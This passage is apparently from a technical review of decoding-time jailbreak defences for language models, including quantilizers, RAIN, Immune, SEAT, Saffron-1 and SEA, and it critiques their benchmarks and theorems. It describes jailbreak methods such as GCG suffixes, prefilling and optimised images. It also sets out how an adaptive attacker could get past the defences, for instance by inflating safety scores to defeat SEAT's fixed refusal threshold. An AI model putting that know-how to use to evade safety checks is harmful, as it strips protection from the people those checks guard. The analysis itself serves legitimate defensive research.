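Replacing best-of-75 with soft best-of-75 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% under position noise. Rule violations fell in all three cases. Khattar and colleagues call this "a modest mitigation", but even that may overstate the effect. Each percentage is based on 600 attempts and has a standard error of about two points. The figures also come from the more successful of four settings for how sharply to favour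 high scores, and no single setting was best throughout.

Unexpectedly, soft selection with two of the flawed simulators gave more safe completions than best-of-75 with the accurate one. A plausible explanation is that even the accurate simulator simulated only five steps ahead, so its score was an imperfect guide to finishing the task. Soft selection may have compensated for that as well as for the errors that Khattar and colleagues introduced. Those errors were random or mechanical, however, and nobody was searching for situations that would make them worse.

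### A guarantee relative to the base model

The repair that Sriraman and Block propose has a long-standing relative in AI safety, the *quantilizer*. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, as ranked by some score. Its appeal is a guarantee that holds however wrong the score may be. Restricting the base distribution to its top fraction q and renormalising multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 1/q. If every answer y causes some amount of harm h(y), which is zero or more, then

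expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base model.

With q = 1/16, the quantilizer causes at most 16 times as much harm as an ordinary draw, even if the reward model gives its highest scores to the worst answers.

The other decoders have caps of the same kind. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, since each of its n draws comes from the base model. The reward-weighted distribution, with rewards between 0 and 1, can multiply it by at most e^(1/β), which is about 20 at β = 1/3. The cap for best-of-n rises with every extra draw, while q and β stay fixed at the values the developer chose. This is why the weighted sampler stayed at 0.02 in the opening example while best-of-5,000 reached 0.99.

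All of these caps are relative to the base model's behaviour on the given prompt. For an ordinary prompt that is reassuring, because a well-trained model rarely gives a dangerous answer, and 16 or 20 times a tiny probability is still small. A jailbreak prompt changes the base model's behaviour before the decoder starts. If 60% of the base model's answers to that prompt are harmful, a cap of 16 times 60% exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. A quantilizer's guarantee usefully limits the probability of harm only while the base model's own probability of harm is below q. For q = 1/16, this means that more than about 94% of the base model's answers must be safe.

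The next table repeats the opening example for prompts that make the misjudged type of answer more common. As before, the reward model gives this type the highest score and all other answers the same lower score.

| Base probability of the misjudged harmful type | Best-of-16 | Best-of-1,024 | Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | Weighted sampling, odds × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.64 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
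| 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

*Probability that each decoder returns the misjudged harmful type.*

In the first row, the methods with a fixed cap do much better than best-of-1,024. By the third row, every method usually returns the harmful answer, whereas a single draw from the base model would return it only 10% of the time.

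An attacker can cause such a shift without knowing anything about the reward model. Suppose the reward model misjudges one in every hundred harmful answers, and 10% of the base model's answers to a prompt are harmful. Each sampled answer then has a 0.001 chance of being both harmful and misjudged. A static jailbreak that raises the harmful share to 90% raises this chance to 0.009, and the chance that best-of-16 returns such an answer rises from 0.016 to 0.13. An adaptive attacker could do more damage by searching for prompts that specifically favour the misjudged answers.

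## RAIN, Immune and SEAT: steering partial answers under jailbreak attack

RAIN, Immune and SEAT score an answer while the base model is still writing it, so they can drop a bad start after a few words and try another. Best-of-n and QAlign score only complete answers. Steering partial answers can produce refusals that the base model would rarely write by itself. But unfinished text is hard to score because the same opening can lead to a dangerous answer or a harmless one.

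### RAIN, an early search method

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, proposed Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference in the same year that GCG appeared. Its test models are long out of date, but it is an early example of guided decoding under an optimised attack. It uses no separate reward model. The base model judges its own text, in a loop:

1. Starting from the text fixed so far, the base model proposes several short continuations. These are the first branches of a search tree.
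2. The program walks down the tree, at each fork taking the branch with the highest v + c · p · √N/(1 + n). Here v is the branch's average score so far, p its probability under the base model, n the number of visits to it, and N the total visits to all branches at that fork. The constant c, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how much the program favours branches it has rarely tried.
3. At the end of the branch, the program asks the base model whether the response is harmful or harmless. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" −1. The program asks again with the two options swapped and averages the results, in case the model simply prefers option A.
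4. The program updates the average score of every branch on the path, and to a lesser extent those of similar neighbouring branches. It then adds new continuations at the end of the path and rewinds to the start.
5. When the most-visited first branch has a high enough average score, or the rounds run out, the program makes one of the first branches permanent and begins again from there.

If the rounds run out, RAIN has to keep a continuation even when every score was bad, because it has no fixed refusal to fall back on. The paper also leaves unclear whether step 5 samples or selects the next continuation, since the text converts visit counts into probabilities while the algorithm takes the most-visited option. RAIN doesn't target the reward-weighted distribution in either case, because the base model's probabilities only guide the search.

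Li and colleagues tested RAIN on AdvBench requests with Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned on ChatGPT data. In what they call the white-box attack, GCG used each model's gradients to find a separate suffix for each request. In the transferred attack, GCG used the 7B and 13B models together to find a single suffix, which they reused on all three model sizes.

| Attack and decoding | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
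|---|---|---|---|
| White-box GCG, ordinary decoding | 86 | 83 | 94 |
| White-box GCG, RAIN | 72 | 38 | 19 |
| Transferred GCG, ordinary decoding | 80 | 79 | 34 |
| Transferred GCG, RAIN | 55 | 32 | 10 |

*Attack success rate in per cent.*

RAIN reduced the success rate of white-box attacks by 14, 45 and 75 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest, and that of transferred attacks by 25, 47 and 24 points. The last drop is small because the transferred suffix worked less often on the 33B model even without RAIN. RAIN stopped 31%, 59% and 71% of the transferred attacks that had succeeded without it, so its relative benefit against these attacks also grew with model size.

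The improvement with model size probably comes from better self-judgement. On ordinary sensitive questions, the original LLaMA models, on which Vicuna is based, judged the harmfulness of their own text correctly 52% of the time at 7B, 60% at 13B and 81% at 30B. Nobody measured that accuracy on text written in response to a GCG suffix, where it could be lower.

"White-box" here refers only to the base model. GCG optimised its suffixes against Vicuna's ordinary decoding, and these suffixes were then used against RAIN. Li and colleagues call this a static attack and explicitly make no claim about adaptive attacks, which they say would require a new attack design. The test therefore leaves out prompts that also make the model misjudge its own text. Such prompts are a serious possibility because the same weights write and judge, so an attacker with Vicuna's gradients also has the judge's. The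 judge also appears to read the conversation with the suffix in it. An adaptive search could reward suffixes that raise the probability of a "harmless" verdict, or it could run the whole RAIN loop and score the final answer.

The static attack was fairly weak. Li and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps with 512 candidates per step, a fifth of the original budget. GCG also mainly targets the opening of the answer, which RAIN can rewind. A stronger attack would search for prompts that make nearly every continuation harmful, so that rewinding would help little.

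The GCG test did not include best-of-n as a baseline. The nearest comparison used ordinary questions on sensitive topics, for which the model generated 500 answers and selected the one it rated highest. With LLaMA 7B, the share of harmless answers was 64.4% for both a single answer and the highest-rated of 500, and 69.3% for RAIN. With LLaMA 30B, it was 82.2% for a single answer, 88.1% for the highest-rated of 500 and 97.0% for RAIN.

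Li and colleagues blame the huge number of possible answers, which makes random search inefficient. That doesn't fit the 7B result very well. Unless each question produced either only harmless answers or only harmful ones, 500 draws must have included harmless answers that a single draw would have missed. The model failed to pick them out, as one would expect from a judge that is right 52% of the time. RAIN may get better results from the same weak judge because it averages many judgments of related text before fixing a few words in place.

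RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary decoding on the larger LLaMA models, compared with 500 times as long to generate 500 answers. Those timings are for ordinary questions. RAIN's overhead was smaller for safer models, so it would presumably take longer on a jailbreak prompt, where more branches fail.

### Immune: weighting one token at a time

Immune is much closer to the reward-weighted sampling of the earlier sections. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *IMMUNE*, designed it for models that accept images as well as text. At each step, the program takes ten candidate tokens from the base model and draws the next token z with probability proportional to

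p(z|s) · exp(Q(s,z)/α),

where s is the prompt plus the answer so far. The number α plays the part of β. Q(s,z) is the average reward of the complete answers that the base model would go on to write after z.

In the earlier example of a prompt with a safe share of 0.001, soft best-of-n with sixteen draws almost never has a safe answer to choose. Immune's rule can still choose one if the safe answers are refusals that all start with the same word, because it scores that word directly, however rarely the base model would sample it. With α = 0.1 and correct values of Q, it chooses the refusal 96% of the time, as the exact weighted distribution would. This works only if the word is among the ten candidates, since weighting can't restore a word that was left out at that step.

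Immune's target is still not quite the reward-weighted distribution. The exact token-level weight, which twist functions approximate, averages exp(r/β) over the possible continuations. Immune averages the reward first and then takes the exponential, which gives less weight to openings that only occasionally lead to a safe answer. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers open with a refusal and are all safe, while 99% open by agreeing and 5% of those turn out safe. With rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 1/3, the exact weighted distribution opens with a refusal 9% of the time and Immune 15% of the time. The difference favours caution in this example, but because of it, theorems about the weighted distribution don't automatically apply to Immune.

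Immune also needs a shortcut to compute Q. Even estimating Q from one sampled continuation per candidate would require the base model to finish ten answers for every token added, or about 1,000 for a 100-token answer. The reported times are too short for that. With LLaVA-1.6, one of the tested models, an average query took 4.93 seconds with Immune and 3.48 seconds without it. The paper's algorithm uses Q as defined and doesn't specify the faster estimate.

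Reward-guided decoding usually scores an unfinished answer either with a network trained to predict the final reward, as in an earlier method called controlled decoding, or by running the reward model on the answer as if it were complete. The choice matters for safety. In a side experiment on the model Qwen-VL, Ghosal and colleagues kept the source of the reward fixed and compared two published ways of estimating its future value. Attack success was 15.3% with one and 12.1% with the other.

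### What Immune's tests covered

The main tests used five open image-and-text models as base models and took the reward from an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, with α = 1. This value means little by itself, because the strength of the steering is also proportional to the spread of the reward model's scores. The rival defences were AdaShield and the one from FigStep, which both add a safety instruction to the prompt, and CoCA, which amplifies the effect of such an instruction on the token probabilities. For each request, Ghosal and colleagues drew three answers and counted the attack as successful if the judge flagged any of them, which is a stricter test of a defence than drawing one answer.

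| Model | Text attacks: no defence | Best rival | Immune | Optimised images: no defence | Best rival | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 60.27 | 19.23 | 2.45 | 64.80 | 40.21 | 16.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.39 | 12.86 | 2.10 | 67.33 | 30.10 | 17.03 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 67.15 | 27.74 | 18.34 | 61.23 | 49.63 | 22.95 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.62 | 33.21 | 32.94 | 70.11 | 53.15 | 26.02 |
| Qwen-VL | 22.99 | 14.42 | 8.58 | 49.47 | 25.24 | 16.98 |

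*Attack success rate in per cent. The image columns give the strongest setting, with no limit on how much the attacker may alter the picture.*

The text attacks came from JailbreakV-28K, a fixed collection of role-play templates, persuasive appeals and logic-based prompts. Immune stopped nearly all of them on the two LLaVA models, but was barely better than CoCA on MiniGPT-4-13B. On MiniGPT-4-7B, one group of logic-based prompts succeeded 44.6% of the time against Immune and 23.0% against CoCA. Two other benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, put the harmful request in the image, for instance as written words. Immune reduced attack success against LLaVA-1.6 from 47.9% to 3.9% in the six main categories of MM-SafetyBench, and against LLaVA-1.5 from 58.6% to 4.2% on FigStep.

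Only the altered images came from an optimiser, which used the base model's gradients to adjust a picture's pixels so that the model would comply with the accompanying request. On LLaVA-1.6, Immune failed over six times as often on these images as on the text attacks, but still far less often than any rival.

These images also couldn't directly attack Immune's reward model, the part that most needs testing, because Llama 3.1 8B reads only text. An altered picture can mislead the base model, but a GCG suffix would reach both models. Ghosal and colleagues say the reward model is "likely not ideal and subject to adversarial attack", but they didn't run such an attack. They list the absence of iterative, white-box and defence-aware attacks among the paper's limitations. They also didn't include best-of-n as a baseline, so the results don't show whether weighting each token works better than choosing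 among complete answers with the same reward model.

Immune increased response time by about 40% on the LLaVA models and 14% on MiniGPT-4-13B, but made Qwen-VL take 2.4 times as long. With Immune, the models averaged 33.75 on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual reasoning, compared with 34.07 undefended and 27.25 with AdaShield.

### What Immune's theorem bounds

Early versions of the paper called the framework "provable". A later version drops that word but still claims "mathematical guarantees against jailbreak attacks". The theorem compares two average rewards. The first is what an ideal policy would earn on ordinary prompts, and the second is what Immune earns on the attacker's prompts. The gap between them is at most

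R_max · √KL(P₀‖P_adv) + α · KL(ρ*‖ρ).

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, P₀ the distribution of ordinary prompts and P_adv that of the attacker's prompts. ρ* is the ideal policy's distribution over answers, and ρ is the base model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem applies directly only to the reward score, not to whether an answer is harmful, so any error the reward model makes in scoring an answer carries over to the theorem's result.

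The first term is a divergence that grows as the attacker's prompts become less like ordinary ones. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, the gap cannot exceed R_max, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1. If an attacker sends the same jailbreak every time, the divergence is infinite unless ordinary users also send only that prompt. Ghosal and colleagues keep it finite by assuming that the attacker minimises the expected reward subject to a penalty for departing from ordinary prompts. GCG applies no such penalty, and its suffixes usually look like gibberish.

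The second term is the coverage problem again. Even in the most favourable case, where any safe answer counts as ideal, KL(ρ*‖ρ) equals ln(1/s), where s is the safe share. This is 1.6 when s is 0.2 and 6.9 when s is 0.001. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the divergence is close to zero because developers have already trained the base model to be safe. That may hold for ordinary prompts, but a successful jailbreak is by definition a prompt on which that training has failed. A developer can shrink the term by lowering α, but this means trusting the reward more.

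The proof also assumes that the decoder is the exact optimum over complete answers, while the real one averages rewards before exponentiating, estimates Q by a shortcut and considers only ten tokens. It further assumes that the attacker picks prompts by the answers that the *undefended* base model gives to them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who can search against the decoding rule before committing to a prompt because the developer fixes that rule in advance. Ghosal and colleagues describe it as an advantage of decoding-time defences that they act after the attacker has committed to a prompt, which is true of any single query but not of such a search. They also note that the guarantee depends on how the prompts arise and that their experiments don't make the same assumptions.

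### SEAT: several branches and a running estimate of risk

SEAT can also refuse outright, whereas RAIN and Immune can refuse only by steering the base model into writing a refusal. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Tan and colleagues who retested GCG, presented SEAT at the language-processing conference ACL in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*. They wanted to stop jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux.

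SEAT writes four answers in parallel. At each step and for each branch, it collects the most likely next tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. A reward model called MRM-1B, which comes from the Saffron-1 project, scores all of these tokens in a single pass. SEAT converts each score to a safety value s between 0 and 1 and computes the step's risk as

U = Σ p(v) · (1 − s(v)),

summed over the candidate tokens v. U is high when the base model puts most of its probability on tokens that the reward model considers unsafe. A single alarming word can make it jump, so SEAT keeps a running average for each branch:

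R_t = 0.8 · R_(t−1) + 0.2 · U_t, with R₀ = 0.

One step with the maximum risk of 1 adds only 0.2 to R, and five tokens later that contribution has fallen to 0.07. Sustained risk has a much larger effect. Tan and colleagues measured an average U of 0.72 on harmful prompts and 0.43 on harmless ones. If U stays at 0.72, R passes 0.43 after five tokens. Although the paper describes risk as accumulating, R is a moving average that gives recent tokens the most weight, so a harmful passage of a few tokens in a long, harmless answer might raise it only briefly.

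SEAT turns R into a safety score for the branch. The score is 0.8 times exp(−γR), where γ is a constant, plus 0.2 times a relative term that compares the branch with the other three. If all four scores fall below 0.75 at the same step, SEAT stops and gives a fixed refusal. Otherwise, it continues to the end and returns the highest-scoring branch. The relative term is always at least 1 for the safest branch, so it makes refusals rarer. Removing it raised wrongful refusals on one benchmark from 3% to 41%.

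The paper is inconsistent about how the branches grow. In the text, each branch samples tokens from the base model, but in the algorithm it always appends the token with the highest safety value. The algorithm would produce four identical branches from the same prompt, so the actual program must sample at some point.

None of SEAT's formulas includes entropy, a measure of how evenly the base model spreads its probability over the next tokens. Tan and colleagues use it only to motivate the method, by showing that on Vicuna it differs between harmful prompts and prompts that merely sound harmful.

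### Refusal accounts for most of SEAT's protection

The main test uses four attacks. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN optimise their prompts, AutoDAN with a genetic algorithm, while DeepInception uses a role-play template. Tan and colleagues took the attack settings from an earlier defence, SafeDecoding, and don't say whether they optimised the prompts against SEAT or against the undefended model. This matters most for PAIR, which could have used SEAT's replies as feedback without changing its method. Best-of-n was a baseline, choosing among four answers with the same reward model as SEAT.

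| Method, on Vicuna-7B | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN | Wrongful refusals, XSTest | Wrongful refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| SafeDecoding | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 100 |
| SCANS | 52 | 68 | 74 | 70 | 6 | 46 |
| Best-of-4 | 90 | 72 | 92 | 72 | – | – |
| SEAT without refusal | 70 | 76 | 82 | 64 | – | – |

*Per cent. XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless requests that sound risky. SCANS is a defence that adjusts the model's internal activations. The last row also removes the smoothing and the exp(−γR) term.*

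SafeDecoding stopped the attacks about as well as SEAT, but refused every harmless request on OR-Bench. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has stronger safety training, attack success with SEAT was between 2% and 8%, and wrongful refusals were 10% and 26%. (Some of these figures vary by a few points between the paper's tables.)

SEAT's large lead over best-of-4 depends on its option to return no answer, whereas best-of-4 must return one of its four. Without that option, 64% to 82% of the attacks succeeded against SEAT, which is close to the best-of-4 results and slightly worse on PAIR. The lead therefore doesn't show that steering partial answers works better than choosing among complete ones. A fair comparison would let best-of-4 refuse when its best score is too low, but Tan and colleagues didn't run one.

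The limit on candidate tokens may help explain why steering alone achieved so little. If an attack gives the agreeing word a probability above 0.8, that word is the only candidate, so SEAT can't choose another. The attack is then easier to detect, though, because U is high. Adding branches didn't reduce attack success either, since SEAT with a single branch already let through none of the four kinds of attack on Vicuna. The extra branches mainly reduce wrongful refusals, because SEAT refuses only if every branch looks dangerous.

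Attack success against SEAT may be somewhat higher than reported. The judge was the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and MRM-1B is fine-tuned from a Llama Guard model of that size, so the judge may well miss the same harmful answers as MRM-1B. SEAT also produced large improvements according to two less closely related judges. On Vicuna, ShieldGemma's average toxicity score fell from 0.36–0.48 without a defence to 0.05–0.15 with SEAT. The sample also seems small. Nearly all the attack success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts per attack, and zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

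SEAT is fast for a method with four branches. On ordinary requests it took 31.4 seconds on average, compared with 22.8 for standard single-answer decoding. On harmful requests it took 22.7 seconds, compared with 24.6, presumably because SEAT refuses early. This speed depends on a reward model that can score all candidates at once. When Llama Guard 1B replaced that model, SEAT's time on GCG prompts to Vicuna rose from 22 seconds to 51, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard it rose to 113.

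Some models were more vulnerable to plain harmful requests than to optimised ones. Dolphin complied with 93% of AdvBench requests without any attack. With SEAT, 23% of plain AdvBench requests succeeded on Dolphin, compared with 8% of GCG prompts and 10% of PAIR prompts. The same held for the base model Falcon. The test sets may differ in difficulty, but the static attack prompts may also contain text that makes the reward model more likely to detect harm. An adaptive optimiser would learn to avoid such text.

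Tan and colleagues also present a theorem that averaging risk over a sequence gives a tighter bound on attack success than judging single tokens. It assumes that harmful prompts have a higher expected risk than harmless ones at every step, which an adaptive attacker would try to change. The bound is also too loose to use. To keep wrongful refusals to at most 10% over 100 tokens, with SEAT's settings and the measured average risk of 0.43 for harmless prompts, the theorem sets the refusal threshold at about 1.7. Risk can't exceed 1, so a monitor with that threshold would never refuse.

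The experiments with SEAT's actual threshold give a better idea of its margin for error. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 16% and PAIR's from 0% to 18%. At 0.65, the rates were 46% and 52%. At the default threshold, only 5% of attack prompts that the researchers hadn't used before succeeded. But adding 0.1 to every branch's safety score has the same effect on the decision to refuse as lowering the threshold by 0.1. An attacker whose prompts raised the scores by that much, and changed nothing else, could therefore expect to succeed about half the time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers may exploit fixed thresholds and decoding rules, and suggest randomising the risk control as future work.

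## Saffron-1 and SafeThink: best-of-n under jailbreak prompts

In the SEAT tests, best-of-4 let through 72% to 92% of jailbreak prompts. Four draws are very few, so those figures are weak evidence about best-of-n with a larger budget. Other experiments used 8 to 64 draws, and in most of them best-of-n still failed on a large share of requests. Some of these experiments help explain why.

### Best-of-32 when the attacker writes the opening

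*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using a fixed amount of computation to improve safety. The base model was Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta, and the reward model was Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's small safety classifier. The attack was *prefilling*, in which the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer (here ten tokens) and the base model must continue it. The continuation was at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. The safety evaluation did not count the supplied opening.

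Prefilling fixes the start of the model's answer. It is not an optimised prompt, because it involves no search and leaves the request in plain words. The attacker needs an interface that lets them write part of the answer. Like GCG, prefilling targets the opening of the answer, but GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeing opening likely, while prefilling makes a harmful opening certain. Best-of-n may still draw an answer with a different opening under a GCG prompt. Under prefilling, an answer is safe only if the model stops complying partway through. This makes prefilling a hard test of coverage, but it is an easy test of the reward model, which never receives an adversarial suffix.

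The comparison included two methods that score unfinished answers. Rebase is a form of beam search, which keeps several unfinished answers, extends each in several ways and continues with the extensions that score best. DeAL uses a tree search that can look a few steps ahead before choosing a continuation, somewhat like RAIN. Qiu and colleagues matched every method's average computation to that of best-of-32.

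| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| DeAL (tree search) | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Rebase (beam search) | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-n | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| Saffron-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

*Attack success rate under prefilling, with equal computation for all the defences. Both benchmarks pair harmful requests with harmful answers.*

Saffron-1 clearly beat best-of-n, which clearly beat the two searches. The HEx-PHI rates are consistent with a set of 330 requests, and at that size the 17-point gap between Saffron-1 and best-of-n is more than four standard errors.

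Best-of-32 failed much more often than the average share of safe answers would suggest. Without a defence, about 10% of the answers on HEx-PHI were safe. If that share were the same for every request, all 32 draws would be harmful for only 3% of requests, yet best-of-32 failed on 58%. Either many requests had almost no chance of a safe answer, or Llama Guard 3 1B often ranked a harmful answer above a safe one. Qiu and colleagues didn't count how often the 32 draws included a safe answer, so their results can't separate the two causes.

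No method in the table samples by reward. Soft best-of-32 could have done better than best-of-32 only where the highest-scoring answer was harmful, and nobody measured how often that happened.

The paper also doesn't name the judge used to measure the attack success rates. If it was a Llama Guard model, the rates for all four defences are probably too low, as with SEAT. The short answers could also lower the rates, because a continuation that begins with a warning and becomes harmful after 32 tokens would count as safe.

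### Why frequent scoring is expensive

Best-of-32 calls the reward model 32 times, once for each answer. A search that scores unfinished answers has to compare several candidates at every step, and an ordinary reward model needs a separate call for each one. With four branches, four candidate tokens for each branch and 32 steps, the search makes 512 calls. Llama Guard 3 1B has about an eighth as many parameters as the base model, but hundreds of calls still take a lot of compute, especially if each one has to read the answer from the beginning.

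Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on a tenth of HEx-PHI. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, attack success was around 50% for best-of-n, 70% for beam search and 80% for tree search. Increasing the candidates per branch from two to four lowered beam search's rate from 78.1% to 56.2%, but raised its computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Looking two steps ahead lowered tree search's rate from 90.6% to 87.5%. The last four rates are multiples of 1/32, so the subset probably contained 32 requests, which would make tree search's improvement a difference of one request.

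Qiu and colleagues conclude that exploring more candidates makes a search less efficient. They define efficiency as

log(limit ÷ computation) ÷ attack success rate,

where the limit is an upper bound on computation that they chose themselves. For beam search they set it at 500 trillion operations. With any limit above about 3,800 trillion, the same two measurements would make four candidates more efficient than two. The direct comparison at equal computation is better evidence, and it does favour best-of-n.

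Saffron-1 also suggests that the searches lose their usual advantage because harmful requests have no single correct answer, so a majority vote can't be used. This doesn't explain why best-of-n did better, since it doesn't use a majority vote either. Another possible reason is that a safety classifier judges the first few words of an answer less accurately than the whole answer, which would lead a search to discard good branches early.

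Saffron-1 keeps the step-by-step search but changes the reward model. Its *multifurcation reward model*, which SEAT later used, reads an unfinished answer s once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. The score for token a estimates the reward of s followed by a.

1. For each of its N branches, it collects the base model's most likely next tokens, up to 80% of the total probability.
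2. It calls the reward model once per branch, which gives the scores of all these candidates.
3. It keeps the N highest-scoring continuations across all the branches.

In the example with four branches and 32 steps, this requires 128 calls instead of 512. The program also stores the calculations for a shared opening once, instead of repeating them for every branch that begins with it.

Training such a model looks expensive, because every position in a text has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Qiu and colleagues avoided most of that cost by training only on the token that actually came next. They took HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic, and used Llama Guard 3 1B to score the text up to each token. This gave 4 million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to minimise

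(M(s)_a − R(sa))²,

where R(sa) is the original classifier's score for the text including the next token a, and M(s)_a is the new model's prediction for that token. Tokens that never appear in the conversations get no such training, so the program gives them a score of minus infinity and never selects them. On a scale from −10 to 10, most of the new model's predictions were within one point of the original's.

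Attack success on HEx-PHI fell as the search kept more branches, from 82.7% with one branch to 66.7% with four, 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64. Each doubling lowered it by between 5 and 12 percentage points. The rates show no sign of reward hacking, although a judge closely related to the reward model could have missed it. On the smaller subset, Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to reduce attack success to 40%, while the best competing method needed about 190 trillion.

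Saffron-1 selects more efficiently, but it doesn't sample from the reward-weighted distribution. Its reward model is unlikely to detect harm more accurately than the classifier it imitates. Like SEAT, it can't choose a safe token that falls outside the most likely 80%. Qiu and colleagues didn't test how often it refuses harmless requests. A developer would need a new reward model for each base model with a different vocabulary.

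### SEA: approaching the weighted distribution with gradients

A direct comparison of best-of-n with a method aimed at the reward-weighted distribution comes from Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. Their method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), begins with an answer from the base model but treats it as a grid of numbers instead of a fixed text. For each position in the answer, the grid holds a score for every token in the vocabulary. SEA repeatedly calculates which small changes to these scores would raise

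log p(y|x) + r(x,y)/β,

makes those changes, and adds some random noise. (The update rule as printed has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) After a few dozen rounds, the program turns the grid back into text.

This procedure, called Langevin sampling, in theory draws from the reward-weighted distribution if it takes enough small steps. SEA revises answers using the reward model's gradients, whereas QAlign has the base model write every revision. SEA can therefore move towards answers that the base model would rarely write.

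Yuan and colleagues tested it on the 520 requests of AdvBench. These requests are harmful, but the main test added no optimised suffix, role-play template or other attack. Three of the four models had little safety training and often complied with plain requests. The reward model was a general preference model with 3 billion parameters, and a separate classifier measured harm.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
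|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 65.96 | 50.77 | 14.42 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-8 | 49.23 | 32.12 | 11.73 | 0.38 |
| Best-of-32 | 43.65 | 28.27 | 8.65 | 0.96 |
| Best-of-64 | 43.85 | 28.27 | 8.85 | 0.77 |
| ARGS (token by token) | 25.96 | 22.50 | 8.27 | 0.19 |
| CBS (chunk by chunk) | 24.81 | 23.65 | 6.35 | 0.96 |
| SEA | 5.58 | 6.92 | 3.85 | 0.19 |

*Harmful answers to AdvBench requests, in per cent. ARGS adds the reward to each candidate token's likelihood. CBS is a beam search over short chunks of text. The Instruct model has had safety training, and the differences in its column come down to a handful of requests.*

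Increasing best-of-n from 32 to 64 draws raised the average reward of the returned answers by 0.7 to 0.9 points on the three less safe models, but the share of harmful answers stayed the same. Part of the problem was that some sets of draws contained no safe answer. Yuan and colleagues found that requests needed more draws to produce a safe answer when the base model gave safe answers less probability. But if this were the whole problem, another 32 draws should have led to safe answers for at least a few more requests. In the remaining cases, the reward model may have scored a fluent harmful answer above a clumsy safe one.

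Token-level and chunk-level search beat best-of-n here, the reverse of the ranking in Saffron-1. The most likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues didn't hold computation equal. With the 8B model, ARGS took 63.3 seconds per answer, while best-of-64 took 7.3. The absence of prefilling probably also helped the searches by letting them steer the answer's opening words.

SEA reduced harmful answers much further in a similar time to best-of-64, taking between 4.7 and 9.2 seconds depending on its settings. Three details of the experiment make this weaker evidence for the weighted distribution than it appears.

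With the 1B model, β was 0.1, which is small for a reward that differed by nearly 7 points on average between SEA's answers and single answers from the base model. Weighting this strong is practically the same as choosing the highest score, so it loses most of the tolerance for small errors.

The random noise, which makes the procedure a sampler, also made little difference. Removing it raised the share of harmful answers from 5.58% to 6.73%, or six more harmful answers across 520 requests.

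Most surprisingly, SEA reduced the share of harmful answers from 65.96% to 31.15% with a single starting point and no reward term. A correct sampler with no reward would reproduce the base model's distribution, so about 66% of its answers should be harmful. Some other part of the procedure must therefore lower the rate. It may be the final step, in which a language model rewrites SEA's answer to complete unfinished sentences and remove repetition. The best-of-n baseline doesn't appear to have had this step.

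Yuan and colleagues ran a smaller test under attack, using prefilling on 50 AdvBench requests. Best-of-n became less safe as the supplied opening grew longer, especially on the safety-trained model, which would normally have refused at the start. SEA kept attack success at 0% on that model for all three lengths. On the less safe 1B model with seven supplied tokens, SEA's attack success rate was 86% lower than that of best-of-32. SEA revises all the later positions together, so a refusal can appear anywhere in the answer. These results are encouraging for defence against a fixed opening, but the test didn't include an optimised prompt.

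An optimised prompt might be a more serious problem for SEA than for best-of-n. SEA uses gradients to search for text that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some text, SEA can find that text even when the base model would almost never write it. Yuan and colleagues found no sign of this on ordinary prompts. Three other language models preferred SEA's answers to a reference in 90% to 93% of comparisons, against 71% to 76% for best-of-128. Switching to a weaker reward model raised the share of harmful answers only from 5.58% to 10.58%.

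### When the base model stops proposing safe steps

SafeThink provides more direct evidence that a jailbreak can leave best-of-n with no safe response to select. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method for models that write out their reasoning about an image and a text before they answer. The paper has the same two lead authors as Immune.

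SafeThink was motivated by the concern that training a model to reason can weaken its safety training. R1-Onevision is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL. On Hades, a benchmark that pairs harmful instructions with images, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% of the time against R1-Onevision.

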